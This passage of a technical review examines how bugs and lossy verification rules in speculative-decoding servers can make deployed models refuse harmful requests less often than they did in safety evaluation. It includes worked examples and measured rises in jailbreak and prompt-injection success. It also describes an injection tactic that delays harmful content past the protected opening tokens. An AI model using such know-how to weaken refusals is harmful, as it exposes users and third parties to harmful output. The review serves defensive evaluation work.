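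The researchers found the faults by comparing greedy answers, token by token, with those of the target model alone. With a batch size of 4 and three pairs of models, none of DSD's answers matched completely, and between 0.2% and 2.1% of BSP's did. A corrected program matched on 92.1% to 96.5% of answers. The researchers diagnosed the faults partly from where the answers first differed. DSD's answers went wrong almost immediately, which suggested wrong position numbers, while BSP's often began correctly and deteriorated as errors built up in the cache.

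DSD also drew the bonus token, which follows a fully accepted draft, from the drafter instead of the target. On its own, this fault would be much harder to notice, because the text would remain fluent. With four draft tokens per round and an 80% chance of accepting each, the target accepts the whole draft in 41% of rounds, so about one output token in eight would come directly from the drafter's distribution. According to Zhang, Dey and colleagues, a system Meta described in 2025 for serving Llama models has the same fault.

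### Sampling settings ignored during verification

Another fault affected vLLM's earlier engine. jeongin601 (2024), in *[Bugfix][SpecDecode] apply sampling parameters to target probabilities for consistency in rejection sampling*, reported that the server applied a request's sampling settings to the drafter but not to the target, whose probabilities it always computed at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded. The acceptance rule uses those probabilities. A comment in the code suggested that an earlier programmer had thought the omission harmless because the server did not use the tokens sampled at that stage.

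The contributor tested the fix with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and an 8-billion-parameter drafter. The requests used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. With one draft token per round, the acceptance rate rose from 65.1% to 81.9%.

The acceptance rate measures speed, but this fault would also have changed the output. The acceptance rule reproduces whatever target distribution it receives, so accepted and replacement tokens would have followed the target model's distribution at temperature 1. Suppose the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 90% and "Sure" 10% at some position. A temperature of 0.6 raises "Sorry" to 97.5%, and the top-p limit then excludes "Sure" completely. With the fault, "Sure" would still appear there 10% of the time when the server was checking a draft. An evaluation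 of the target model at the requested settings would not have revealed the fault.

When the software can't apply a setting correctly, it is safer to switch speculation off or reject the request. LiuXiaoxuanPKU's code switched speculation off for requests that used top-p or top-k (top-k limits sampling to a fixed number of the most likely tokens). vLLM code also listed repetition penalties and several other settings as incompatible with speculation. More recent vLLM code returns an error for one unsupported combination instead of ignoring the setting.

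### Draft probabilities that never reach the sampler

The acceptance rule divides the target's probability by the drafter's, so the server must store the drafter's probabilities until it checks the draft. bedeks (2026), in *[Bugfix][Spec Decode] Wire draft_probs into probabilistic draft_model rejection*, found that vLLM's newer engine passed an empty value instead, and the acceptance code used a fallback. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 0.6-billion-parameter drafter, supplying the real probabilities raised the acceptance rate from 22% to 45%.

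This fault probably slowed the server without changing the distribution of its output. If the fallback sets q to 1, as for drafts from a lookup table, the output keeps the target's distribution whichever token the drafter proposes, even if the drafter picks tokens at random.

A year earlier, WoosukKwon (2025), in *[V1][Spec Decode] Always use argmax for sampling draft tokens* described a similar bug. At temperatures above zero, the drafter sampled at random, but the acceptance code ignored the drafter's probabilities. The stopgap was to have the drafter always propose its most likely token, which makes it correct to treat q, the drafter's probability for that token, as 1. At temperature 0.7, this reduced the average number of tokens per target pass from 3.25 to 2.89.

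WoosukKwon explained that storing the probabilities is difficult because the server may check a draft token several steps later, or never. bedeks's fix therefore had to reorder the stored values to match the requests, and it included a test of the reordering. A reordering error would be worse than having no probabilities, because the software could use another request's q and accept harmful drafts far too often. A drafting program that reported false probabilities would have the same effect.

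### Telling a fault from rounding

A batch-invariant mode should remove differences due to rounding and leave those due to faults, which helps to separate the two. Kadadekar's label changes disappeared in this mode. The results were less clear for SGLang with EAGLE, a drafter built for a particular target model. Zhang, Dey and colleagues found that the deterministic mode raised the share of exactly matching answers from 69.8% to 85.0% on Vicuna, an open chat model, but only from 47.7% to 50.6% on Qwen3. They attribute most of the mismatches to rounding, but the Qwen3 result gives that explanation little support because about half the answers still differed. The result does not prove a fault either, because Qin and colleagues showed that deterministic modes can fail to remove differences between single-pass and token-by-token computation. Token forcing, which compares the two systems' probabilities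 on the same fixed text, would help to distinguish one early flip from a persistent error.

The distinction between rounding and software faults matters for safety because rounding has no known general tendency towards unsafe answers, whereas a fault can push behaviour in any direction. A fault that draws bonus tokens from the drafter makes the service safer or less safe depending on how the drafter behaves. A server that ignores a low temperature setting gives unlikely answers more often, including harmful answers from a model that usually refuses. Misaligned text may improve a safety score, because a grader looking for harmful instructions will find none in a string of repeated words. Ordinary capability questions would expose this damage quickly, but they could easily miss a fault that leaves the text fluent.

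## How lossy verification changes the output

Exact verification limits how much time a drafter can save, because the rejection rate equals the total variation distance between the drafter's and the target's distributions. Xian, He and colleagues (2026) note in *VIA-SD* that rejections can therefore fall only if one of these distributions changes. An operator can train a drafter that imitates the target more closely, or can use lossy verification, which relaxes the acceptance rule and lets the output drift from the target's distribution p.

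Supporters of lossy verification argue that an exact match to the target's distribution is stricter than most uses require. Hao and Mou (2026), in *Cactus*, point out that slight changes to the distribution, such as a different temperature or a top-k limit, are usually acceptable. The exact rule can also reject a good token because the drafter is overconfident. If the target gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the drafter gives it 0.9, the software rejects 44% of these proposals. Accepting them all does little harm when the choice is between two wordings of the same sentence, but when the choice is between refusing and complying, it changes how often the system refuses, which is what the safety evaluation measured.

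### Lossy options in serving software

Several serving programs offer lossy verification rules. In August 2026, Modular's *SpeculativeConfig*, a configuration page for the company's serving software, listed "typical-acceptance" as the default for two common types of drafter. In the research literature, this rule accepts any draft token whose probability under the target exceeds a threshold. If Modular used the term in that sense, operators who left the setting alone served an altered distribution. By November, Modular had removed the setting from the page. The page still listed relaxed acceptance, off by default, for "thinking", the reasoning text that some models write before their answer.

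NVIDIA's software has a similar option. *Pushing Latency Boundaries*, NVIDIA's guide to running the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, describes a rule that accepts a draft token in the reasoning text if it is among the target's N most likely tokens and its probability is within a margin δ of the top token's. The final answer is still verified strictly. SGLang's documentation lists acceptance thresholds that default to 1.0, with lower values accepting drafts more readily, and a separate option that preserves the target's distribution. Zhang and colleagues count vLLM among the programs that support relaxed rules, but according to vLLM's documentation, its sampler strictly follows the exact algorithm of Leviathan and colleagues.

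Strictly verifying the final answer is not enough to restore the evaluated behaviour, because the target's answer depends on the reasoning before it. If relaxed acceptance makes the reasoning more likely to conclude that a harmful request is legitimate, the target will comply more often, even though every token of the answer follows p. The margin can also be wide. Modular's page lists N = 10 and δ = 0.6. If these parameters work as NVIDIA describes, all ten candidates pass whenever the top token's probability is below 0.6, however unlikely the tenth one is.

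### Rules that blend the two models

Every rule in this family has two parts: the probability h(x) of accepting a draft token x, and the distribution r(x) that supplies a replacement after a rejection. Zhang and colleagues write the resulting output as

output(x) = q(x) × h(x) + R × r(x),

where R is the total probability of rejection. The exact rule chooses h and r so that this sum equals p(x). Lossy rules raise h for some tokens, and some also change r.

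*Interpolation* verifies the draft against a mixture of the target p and the drafter q instead of the target alone. The software accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, s(x)/q(x)), where s = λp + (1 − λ)q, and draws replacements from the positive part of s − q. The proof for exact verification applies with s in place of p, so the output follows s. In the three-token example, the target gives "Sure" a probability of 0.08 and the badly aligned drafter gives it 0.70. With λ at one half, "Sure" opens the answer with probability 0.39, almost five times as often as under the target.

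Some methods vary λ from one position to the next. The method in *DIVERSED* (2026) predicts λ from both models' internal states. Fuzzy speculative decoding uses only the two extremes of λ, with the drafter's distribution where the models are closer than a set threshold and the target's elsewhere. A strict threshold would protect the refusal in the example, because the two models are 0.70 apart there.

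*Lenience* divides the target's probability by a factor ℓ between 0 and 1 before the comparison, so that the software accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/(ℓq(x))). Replacements come from the same residual distribution as in the exact rule. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* derives the output in three cases:

- If q(x) ≤ p(x), the output probability lies between q(x) and p(x).
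- If p(x) < q(x) ≤ p(x)/ℓ, it equals q(x).
- If q(x) > p(x)/ℓ, it equals p(x)/ℓ.

When ℓ is one half, "Sure" falls under the third case and its probability doubles to 0.16. The software rejects 60% of drafts and replaces them all with "I", whose final probability is 0.80.

In all three cases, the output probability is at most p(x)/ℓ. This bound limits the ratio between the served and evaluated probabilities, which a small total variation distance does not. A token that the target never produces stays impossible, and when ℓ is 1/2, a one-in-a-million token rises to at most two in a million. The factor compounds over an answer, so a sequence of n tokens can become up to (1/ℓ)ⁿ times as likely. If the first five tokens determine whether the model complies, the same ℓ raises a one-in-a-million chance of compliance to at most 32 in a million. Over 500 tokens, the bound is too loose to be useful,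 and keeping it to a factor of 2 would require an ℓ of about 0.9986, which is almost the same as the exact rule. The real increase is usually much smaller than the bound, because the factor applies only where the drafter overestimates a token.

Small changes to the formula can remove this protection. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that adds a constant ε to the acceptance probability, making it min(1, p(x)/q(x) + ε). With ε at 0.1, the probability of "Sure" rises to 0.15, much as it does under lenience. But if the target gives a dangerous token a probability of one in a million and the drafter gives it 0.70, the additive rule outputs it 7% of the time. Another published variant replaces p/ℓ with p^ℓ. With ℓ at one half, this raises the ceiling for a one-in-a-million token to one in a thousand.

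With *learned judges*, a classifier can accept tokens that the exact rule would reject. When the drafter gives a token more probability than the target does, the token ends up with the drafter's probability if the judge approves it and the target's otherwise. In the example, a judge that approves "Sure" raises its probability to 0.70, and one that approves neither token leaves the target's distribution unchanged.

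The result depends on which draft tokens the judge learned to accept. AutoJudge, the method the study tested, builds its training data by swapping a draft token into the target model's answer and letting the target finish from there. If the final answer to a mathematics problem stays the same, or the finished program still passes its tests, the swap is labeled unimportant. These data contain no examples of a swap that turns a refusal into compliance, so it is unknown how the judge would treat "Sure" after a harmful request.

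Hao and Mou's method, Cactus, instead limits how far the rule may move the target's distribution. When the drafter proposes a token with target probability p, the software raises that probability to p + √(2δp(1 − p)), capped at 1, and applies the exact rule to the adjusted distribution. The setting δ controls the divergence from the target. With δ at 0.75, one of the two values in their main tests, the probability of "Sure" in the example rises to 0.41, and a one-in-a-million token can become about 1,200 times as likely, because the square root of a tiny number is much larger than the number.

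### Rules that accept any token in an allowed set

A second family checks only whether a draft token belongs to a set that the target's distribution defines. Any token in the set passes, whatever its exact probability. If the software redraws rejected tokens in the same way, the output is the drafter's distribution restricted to that set and rescaled:

output(x) = q(x) / Σ q(x′) for tokens in the set, and 0 for the rest.

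The target decides which tokens can appear, and the drafter decides how often each one does.

SpecCascade, a speculative cascade that chooses between the models at every token, can use a min-p set, which contains every token whose target probability is at least a base fraction of the top token's. With a base of 0.05, the threshold in the example is 0.05 × 0.90, or 0.045, so "I" and "Sure" pass and the third token does not. Rescaling raises the drafter's probabilities for "I" and "Sure" from 0.20 and 0.70 to 0.22 and 0.78. The system then opens with "Sure" 78% of the time, compared with 8% for the target alone. Drawing replacements for rejected tokens from the target instead would lower that only to 71%.

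A slightly different threshold reverses the outcome. With a base of 0.1, the threshold is 0.09, so "Sure" fails and every answer opens with "I". Changing the temperature can have the same effect, because it moves tokens in and out of the set.

Typical acceptance, which comes from a system called Medusa, makes the threshold depend on how uncertain the target is. The software accepts x if

p(x) > min(ε, a × exp(−H)),

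where H is the entropy of the target's distribution, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. When the target has many plausible continuations, the second term shrinks and more tokens pass. In the example H is about 0.38. With a set to √ε, as is common, "Sure" passes at an ε of 0.05 and fails at 0.1.

*Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026) shows how an operator might pick ε. The researchers tried values from 0.02 to 0.8 on 512 school mathematics prompts and used a statistical test to keep only those within a chosen risk limit. For one pair of Llama models, this led to an ε of 0.1 and 13.8% more accepted tokens per target pass. The guarantee concerns the risk measured on mathematics prompts, so it doesn't establish which side of the threshold a compliant opening falls on.

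The table shows how the rules apply to the three-token example. The last column replaces "Sure" with a token that has probability 0.000001 under the target and 0.70 under the drafter.

| Rule | Drafts accepted | "I" | "Sure" | Other | One-in-a-million token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 30% | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.000001 |
| Additive, ε = 0.1 | 38% | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Lenience, ℓ = 0.5 | 40% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.000002 |
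| Interpolation, λ = 0.5 | 65% | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Cactus, δ = 0.75 | 71% | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.0012 |
| Min-p set, base 0.05 | 90% | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge that approves the drafter's choice of "Sure" or the rare token | 92% | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

The min-p rule excludes very unlikely tokens, so it looks safest in the last column, but it can still make rare answers common. An answer can be rare because it needs several moderately unlikely tokens in a row, all of which the rule allows. If a harmful answer needed six tokens, each with the same probabilities as "Sure", the target would write it about once in four million attempts, and the min-p system would write it 22% of the time.

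### The least that extra acceptance can cost

No choice of rule avoids the trade-off between acceptance and accuracy of the distribution. The output differs from the draft only when the software rejects a token, so the distance between the output and q is at most the rejection rate. The distance from p to q is at most the distance from p to the output plus the distance from the output to q. It follows that

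TV(output, p) ≥ TV(p, q) − rejection rate.

The exact rule's rejection rate equals TV(p, q), so each percentage point of acceptance beyond the exact rule's adds at least 0.01 to the output's distance from the target at that position. In the example, any rule that accepts 65% of drafts instead of 30% must move the output by at least 0.35. Interpolation moves it by exactly 0.35. The min-p rule raises acceptance by 60 percentage points but moves the output by 0.70, more than the minimum of 0.60.

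The two models may agree on ordinary text, so a high acceptance rate there does not mean that the lossy rule has changed the output much. The harm arises where they disagree, and the small speedup of exact verification on jailbreaks suggests that they often disagree about refusals. For Zhang and colleagues' 0.6- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 pair, lossy rules raised the average speedup on mathematics and programming only from 1.73 to 1.79. They raised it from 1.05 to 1.49 on jailbreaks and prompt injections, so most of the extra speed came on prompts where exact verification had been rejecting the drafter's tokens.

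Adding a third model can also change the output. Xian and colleagues send draft tokens of medium confidence to a slimmed-down version of the target that skips some of its layers, and this version may write the replacement. The method cuts the rejection rate by 0.10 to 0.22 and runs 10% to 20% faster than strong existing methods, but some of the output comes from a reduced model whose refusals may differ from the full target's.

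### Why the first tokens of a refusal matter

Lossy verification is most harmful when it changes a token that the rest of the answer depends on. For example, once it accepts "Sure", the target model may give a compliant continuation a high probability, and even exact verification of the remaining tokens would accept it.

Zhang and colleagues express this as a bound on how much a lossy rule can change any score between 0 and 1, such as the refusal rate:

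change in the score ≤ Σ TVₜ × Iₜ.

TVₜ is the distance between the output distribution and the target's distribution at position t. The sensitivity Iₜ is the most that the choice of token at position t can change the expected score if the target generates everything after it. The proof starts with an answer generated entirely by the target, then switches one position at a time to the lossy rule. Each switch changes the expected score by at most TVₜ × Iₜ, and these changes add up to the total change.

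Suppose that in the three-token example, "I" always leads to a refusal and the other two tokens never do. The sensitivity is then 1 at the first position and 0 afterwards. Interpolation at one half moves the first token's distribution by 0.35, so the refusal rate falls by the full 0.35, from 0.90 to 0.55. Distortion later in the answer might make the wording worse but could not change whether the model refused.

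To estimate the sensitivity in real models, the researchers took several likely tokens at a position, had the target complete the answer many times from each, and compared the average scores. On jailbreaks and prompt injections, the sensitivity was concentrated in the first few tokens. On mathematics and programming, it was spread more evenly, since a mistake at any step can ruin the result. The distance between the lossy output and the target was also largest at the start of the answer and then fell quickly. On the safety tests, both factors in the bound were therefore large at the start of the answer.

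### Measured losses in accuracy

Most studies of lossy rules measure accuracy. Many early results for allowed-set rules looked better than they should have because they were compared with the unrestricted target. Excluding unlikely tokens can itself improve answers, and the target can do this alone with ordinary min-p sampling, so the fair baseline is the target with the same exclusions. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* compared SpecCascade with this baseline and found a gap of 0.38 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 6.67 points on AIME, a much harder competition. An AIME year has only 30 problems, so a 6.67-point gap could be just two problems, and the trend with difficulty rests partly on a small sample.

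The results for EAGLE-3, a recent version of the EAGLE drafter, are stronger evidence. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama target, typical acceptance did worse than its matched baseline on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Matched baseline | Typical acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 76.12% | 69.84% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 62.17% | 56.88% |
| INCLUDE (multilingual knowledge) | 36.73% | 27.91% |
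| BFCL (tool use) | 86.30% | 81.40% |

These figures average over several threshold settings. In return, the system generated about 16% more tokens per second on MATH.

A better drafter would not remove this distortion in EAGLE-3 as tested. In standard speculative decoding, the drafter samples its proposals from q, so an allowed-set rule approaches the matched baseline as q approaches p. EAGLE-3 instead proposes a fixed list of candidates at each position, and the rule takes the first one in the allowed set. The output at that position is then a single token with probability 1, even if the drafter's probabilities match the target's perfectly. In the example with the min-p set, every answer would be a refusal if the drafter listed "I" first, and would open with compliance if it listed "Sure" first. Improving the drafter may change which token comes first, but it would not restore the proportions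 measured in the evaluation.

Unlike rounding errors, lossy errors also have a consistent direction. In one tool-use task, the target wrote a squared variable in Python notation, as x**2. SpecCascade output x^2, the drafter's usual form, and the grader marked it wrong. This mismatch occurred 14 times across settings and random seeds, always in the same direction. A drafter's habit of complying with certain requests could reach users just as consistently.

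The evidence for lenience is much more favourable. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen target, accuracy under lenience stayed close to that of exact verification on all four benchmarks. The researchers traced this to the ceiling at p/ℓ. On programming problems, the model solved 75.7% with exact verification, between 75.1% and 75.9% with a rule that had the ceiling, and between 50.3% and 66.1% with a rule that blended the models without a ceiling. But the ceiling also limited the gain. Averaged over its settings, lenience raised accepted tokens per step on these problems by only 2%.

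A well-trained judge can produce more accurate output than exact verification, though not on every subject. A judge trained mostly on mathematics averaged 83.1% on MATH, compared with 76.5% for exact verification, while accepting more tokens. A judge trained mostly on programming averaged only 64.5% on MATH. On multilingual knowledge, the mathematics judge scored 63.0%, below the 68.2% for exact verification.

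Hao and Mou report that Cactus largely held its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With an 8-billion-parameter target and 20 draft tokens per round, Cactus scored 40.0%, typical acceptance 38.9% and exact verification 42.9%. The target alone averaged 41.1%. The version of GPQA they used has only about 200 questions, so these differences could be due to chance.

Even when lossy verification improves accuracy, it changes behaviour, which matters for whether a safety evaluation transfers. If a judge corrects the target's arithmetic, the served distribution differs from the evaluated one, and refusals could become more or less common. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* uses only benchmarks whose answers a program can check, and it excludes open-ended dialogue from its conclusions. Many tests also use short outputs, which leave little room for errors to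 build up. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) reviews papers that introduced lossy rules needing no extra training, and finds that those reporting a maximum output length set it at a few hundred tokens.

### Measured losses in safety

Zhang and colleagues provide direct evidence on refusals. They tested six lossy rules and exact verification on the same four benchmarks, mostly at temperature zero. For each lossy rule, they averaged the results across settings from cautious to aggressive. The rates below are their scores for the two smaller target models, converted back to percentages.

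| Test | Model pair | Target alone | Exact verification | Lossy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks resisted | Qwen3 0.6B/8B | 90% | 91% | 74% |
| Jailbreaks resisted | Llama 1B/8B | 92% | 84% | 66% |
| Injections resisted | Qwen3 0.6B/8B | 82% | 75% | 58% |
| Injections resisted | Llama 1B/8B | 83% | 82% | 64% |
| School mathematics solved | Qwen3 0.6B/8B | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| School mathematics solved | Llama 1B/8B | 82% | 81% | 79% |

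An operator who checked only the mathematics scores would have seen a drop of two or three points and missed that the share of successful jailbreaks on the Qwen system rose from about 10% to 26%. Resistance to attacks also often started to fall once the software accepted about 30% of draft tokens, whereas for several rules accuracy did not fall until about 70%.

The averages include aggressive settings that a careful operator might never use, so they do not predict the loss in any particular service. Results also varied widely between rules. The Qwen pair resisted about 59% of jailbreaks with SpecCascade and about 89% with a rule called MARS, almost the same as the target. MARS accepts the target's second choice only when it scores close to the first, so it keeps a refusal that scores well above the alternative. MARS was barely faster than exact verification on jailbreaks but somewhat faster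 on programming. The Llama pair resisted 77% of jailbreaks with MARS, compared with 84% under exact verification.

*When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) reports that, in tests on Qwen3 models, relaxed rules increased acceptance of draft tokens most at positions where the target's leading tokens had similar probabilities. Under a rule like MARS, the draft model would therefore be more likely to change the response to a borderline request that the target barely refuses than to one it refuses firmly.

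The gap between safety and ordinary accuracy was less clear for larger targets. On Zhang and colleagues' scale, 0 means the system matches the drafter and 1 means it matches the target. Lossy systems with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 target scored 0.73 on jailbreaks and 0.65 on programming, and those with a 70-billion-parameter Llama target scored 0.57 and 0.50. A programming test would have revealed a problem in these larger systems, though it did not in the smaller ones.

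*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* is better read as further evidence about exact verification than as a contradiction of these results. Its author, Kadadekar, ran 953 prompts on each of three model pairs with a setting labelled typical acceptance, and found that only two to four safety labels changed per pair. But the setting was vLLM's "probabilistic" option, and vLLM's documentation describes its sampler as exact. Swapping in a drafter trained to prefer harmful answers also left every byte of the output unchanged, which would be very unlikely under a lossy rule.

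Because the first tokens matter so much, Zhang and colleagues propose SecureSD, a partial remedy that applies the exact rule to the first L tokens of an answer and a lossy rule to the rest. For the smaller Qwen pair, applying the exact rule to the first token restored jailbreak resistance to about the target's level. The Llama pair needed four tokens because its lossy output stayed further from the target for longer. Speed hardly changed for either pair, and the benefit for the Qwen pair was similar at temperatures from 0 to 1.

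An attacker could try to delay the harmful part until after the protected tokens. The researchers tested this with 200 injections that first made the model repeat the original question. With the first 12 tokens protected, the Qwen system resisted 60.5% of these attacks, compared with 41.5% without protection and 62.5% for the target alone. The researchers suggest that when the opening is close to the target's, the drafter's later proposals are less likely to pass. This is encouraging, but the rule doesn't guarantee it, and the bound still allows a large change if the decisive token comes late.

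Reasoning models could pose that problem without any attacker. If the output begins with long reasoning, a window of a few tokens ends well before the model decides whether to refuse. NVIDIA's option relaxes verification for the reasoning but not for the answer, so the decision may also fall in the relaxed part. None of the six rules that Zhang and colleagues tested relaxes only the reasoning, so their results do not show how many refusals such an option would change.

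## Sampling temperature: from greedy tests to sampled service

Safety testers often use greedy decoding because its results are easier to repeat, while chat services usually sample at a temperature above zero. A service that samples with a drafter therefore differs from a greedy evaluation of its target model in both the added drafter and the higher temperature. Under exact verification, adding the drafter should change nothing, and a large test of refusals at temperature zero supports this. Raising the temperature can change how often a model refuses, even without a drafter.

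### Refusals with and without a drafter

Kadadekar published that test in June 2026 as *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*. The experiments ran on vLLM 0.19 with three pairs of small models. In one pair, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model drafted for a 3-billion-parameter one. In another, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model drafted for a 3-billion-parameter target, and in the third, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model drafted for a 1.5-billion-parameter target.

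Each system answered 953 prompts. Of these, 468 tested safety: 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, 120 jailbreaks, 198 questions about social bias and 50 about truthfulness. The other 485 were knowledge and reasoning questions, which served as controls. A program labelled the answers by searching them for fixed text patterns.

The core of the study contains 16,783 answers. The five models working alone produced 4,765 of them, and the three pairs produced 2,859 under each of two acceptance settings. The remaining 6,300 came from varying the draft length between 1 and 12 tokens on 420 of the safety prompts.

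With the stricter acceptance setting, 2,592 of the 2,859 answers (90.66%) were byte-for-byte identical to those of the target alone. Kadadekar attributes the differences in the other 267 to rounding. The safety label changed in ten of these, and the capability label changed in one. On AdvBench, each system refused exactly as often as its target, which was 79% of the time for the Llama pair and 97% and 98% for the Qwen pairs.

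Kadadekar also trained the Llama drafter to prefer harmful answers by reversing the labels in a dataset of human preferences. On its own, the retrained drafter refused only 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the original. The system's output was byte-for-byte identical with either drafter in all 4,006 comparisons. Its refusal rate stayed at 79%, the same as the 3-billion-parameter target's, whether the drafter refused more often than the target or less often.

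This is expected from the acceptance rule. At temperature zero, only the target's top token has any probability, so the software accepts that token if the drafter proposes it and otherwise substitutes it for the drafter's choice.

Rounding probably also explains why changing the drafter altered none of the answers while removing it altered 9% of them. The target checks blocks of the same size with either drafter, but generates one token at a time without one. The output would also be identical if the server had kept using the old drafter by mistake. The acceptance rate can rule this out, because a target that usually refuses should reject far more of the harmful drafter's opening tokens.

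### The three criteria

Kadadekar combines three criteria into a procedure called the Typical-Acceptance Invariance Screen, or TAIS, which others could apply to their own servers.

The first criterion is byte identity. A system is rated "strong" if at least 99.5% of its answers are identical to the reference answers, and "moderate" if fewer are identical but it meets the other two criteria. The core comparison was rated moderate, with 90.66% of answers identical.

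The second is an equivalence test, which assumes that the two rates differ by at least some margin, here 3 percentage points, unless the data show otherwise. The system passes only if the data reject a difference of 3 points or more in both directions. At the usual 5% level, this means that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie between −3 and +3 points. An ordinary significance test instead assumes that the rates are equal, so a small study can easily miss a difference that exists.

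The third is a limit on Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two proportions:

h = |2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂|

The formula gives more weight to gaps near 0% and 100%, where a few points are a larger relative change. A rise from 50% to 53% gives an h of 0.06, and a rise from 97% to 100% gives 0.35. TAIS requires h to be below 0.1. For comparison, Kadadekar calculated h values between 0.53 and 1.30 for a published method that uses a safety-trained drafter to deliberately change the target's behaviour.

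A limit of 0.1 is still loose for a model that rarely fails. The share of harmful requests it does not refuse could rise from 2% to 3.6%, and h would still be just under 0.1. Kadadekar chose the limit after seeing the data, at about four times the largest difference in AdvBench refusals, and suggests that others avoid this circularity by using 0.2 as a conservative default. But a limit of 0.2 is easier to pass, since it would allow the share of requests not refused to rise from 2% to 5.7%.

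### How a 2.7-point difference passed a 3-point test

The reported equivalence results are difficult to accept. For the larger Qwen pair, the safety score on jailbreaks was 40.8% in one run and 43.5% in another, and the paper lists this 2.7-point difference as passing the 3-point test. The runs used different 16-bit number formats, fp16 and bf16, so the difference is weak evidence about speculative decoding, but the pass shows that something is wrong with the test.

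For an observed difference of 2.7 points to pass a test with a 3-point limit, the margin of error must be below 0.3 points. That would take about 147,000 answers per run if the answers were independent. If both runs used the same prompts and were compared prompt by prompt, the test would still need about 7,900 prompts, even if every changed label moved in the same direction. The study had 120 jailbreaks. The pass would make sense if the rule only checked whether the observed difference was below 3 points.

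The paper reports that the smallest difference the study could reliably detect was 7.4 to 8.3 points for each pair, more than twice the equivalence margin. Two of the 27 core equivalence tests failed, both on knowledge or reasoning questions where the target and the speculative system each scored 100%. The paper treats these failures as a quirk of the formula, which breaks down when the scores don't vary. Perfect scores are also hard to believe for models this small, so those tests may not have measured correct answers.

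The 48,072 further answers come from the same 953 prompts, so they add less evidence than a reader might expect from their number. Half of them repeated the core experiments with two new random seeds. Greedy decoding does not use the seed, and the answers were identical, so the repetition confirmed that the server was stable but added no evidence about other prompts.

The label changes are better evidence than the equivalence tests. If all ten safety changes occurred on safety prompts, they affected 0.7% of the 1,404 comparisons. The overall safety rate then moved by at most 0.7 percentage points, because an average rate cannot move by more than the share of labels that changed. Allowing for chance in the choice of prompts raises this limit to about 1.2 points. The study therefore supports its main conclusion for these models, but only on average across the safety tests, and its grader can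 misread a reworded refusal.

Kadadekar also ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama target with an 8-billion-parameter drafter, but did not run the target alone. The combined system refused 84% of AdvBench requests, with a reported 95% confidence interval of 81% to 86%. That interval treats 700 answers as independent, but they come from seven greedy runs on the same 100 prompts. Counting each prompt once widens the interval to about 76% to 90%. Without a run of the target alone, even a precise refusal rate could not show whether the drafter had changed anything. Kadadekar therefore calls the run a plausibility check and leaves it out of the equivalence results.

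### Whether the study tested a lossy rule

The paper calls its second acceptance setting "typical acceptance", after a lossy rule, and concludes that it did not reduce safety. But the setting was vLLM's "probabilistic" option, which uses exact verification, as does "strict", the other option in the study. The study did not use the third option in vLLM's documentation, "synthetic", which targets an acceptance rate set by the operator and so does not guarantee that outputs follow the target model's distribution.

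The two settings may have run the same procedure. In April 2026, bedeks, a vLLM contributor, reported that when a separate model did the drafting, the "probabilistic" setting never received the drafter's probabilities, and the server used a fallback. The study used separate draft models and a version of vLLM from about that time. Wherever the paper gives safety rates for both settings, they match exactly, at 37.29% with the harmful drafter and 36.32% with the 70-billion-parameter target. But two different exact procedures would also match at temperature zero, so we can't tell from these figures which code ran.

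A greedy test might not reveal a lossy rule. Suppose the rule accepts any token in a set defined by the target's probabilities, and the software computes the set after applying the temperature. At temperature zero, the set contains only the top token, so the output is identical to the target's. Kadadekar argues similarly that the acceptance method should not matter in greedy decoding.

The argument fails for rules that blend in the drafter's distribution or use the target's scores from before the temperature is applied. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested lossy rules mostly at temperature zero and still found large losses in jailbreak resistance. The identical output with a harmful drafter is therefore evidence against some kinds of lossy rule, but it does not rule out an allowed-set rule that takes effect only at higher temperatures.

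### What exactness requires above zero

Above temperature zero, the server uses parts of the algorithm that a greedy test doesn't run, such as random acceptance and sampling from the residual distribution. It must also use the correct target distribution, which is the one produced by applying temperature, top-k and top-p.

When LiuXiaoxuanPKU added random sampling to vLLM's newer engine in March 2025, the contributor was unsure how the acceptance rule should handle top-k and top-p. Another contributor pointed to the original paper by Leviathan and colleagues, where the method is to adjust the target's distribution first and then apply the ordinary rule to the result. vLLM's current code follows this order, dividing the target's scores by the temperature and then applying top-k and top-p before it tests the draft.

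A comment at the top of the same file still states that speculative decoding does not support top-k and top-p, so code comments are a poor guide to what a server does. The file also has no visible min-p step. Operators who use min-p should check that the server either applies it to draft tokens or rejects the request.

The order in which the software applies temperature and top-p also matters. In the three-token example, the target gives "I" a probability of 0.90, "Sure" 0.08 and the other token 0.02. Suppose the temperature is 0.5 and top-p is 0.95. If the software applies temperature first, "I" rises to 0.992 and reaches the top-p limit alone, so "Sure" never appears. If it applies top-p first, "Sure" is kept and then appears 0.8% of the time. A compliant opening could therefore be possible in a service but impossible in its evaluation, or the reverse, even when both use the same two settings.

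The drafter's temperature, by contrast, affects only speed, as long as verification is exact and uses the drafter's true probabilities. In the example, the drafter gives "I" 0.20, "Sure" 0.70 and the other token 0.10. With both models at temperature 1, the target accepts 30% of the drafts. Raising the drafter's temperature to 2 increases acceptance to 38%, because the flatter distribution proposes "Sure" less often. A greedy drafter always proposes "Sure", which lowers acceptance to 8%. In all three cases, the output opens with "Sure" 8% of the time.

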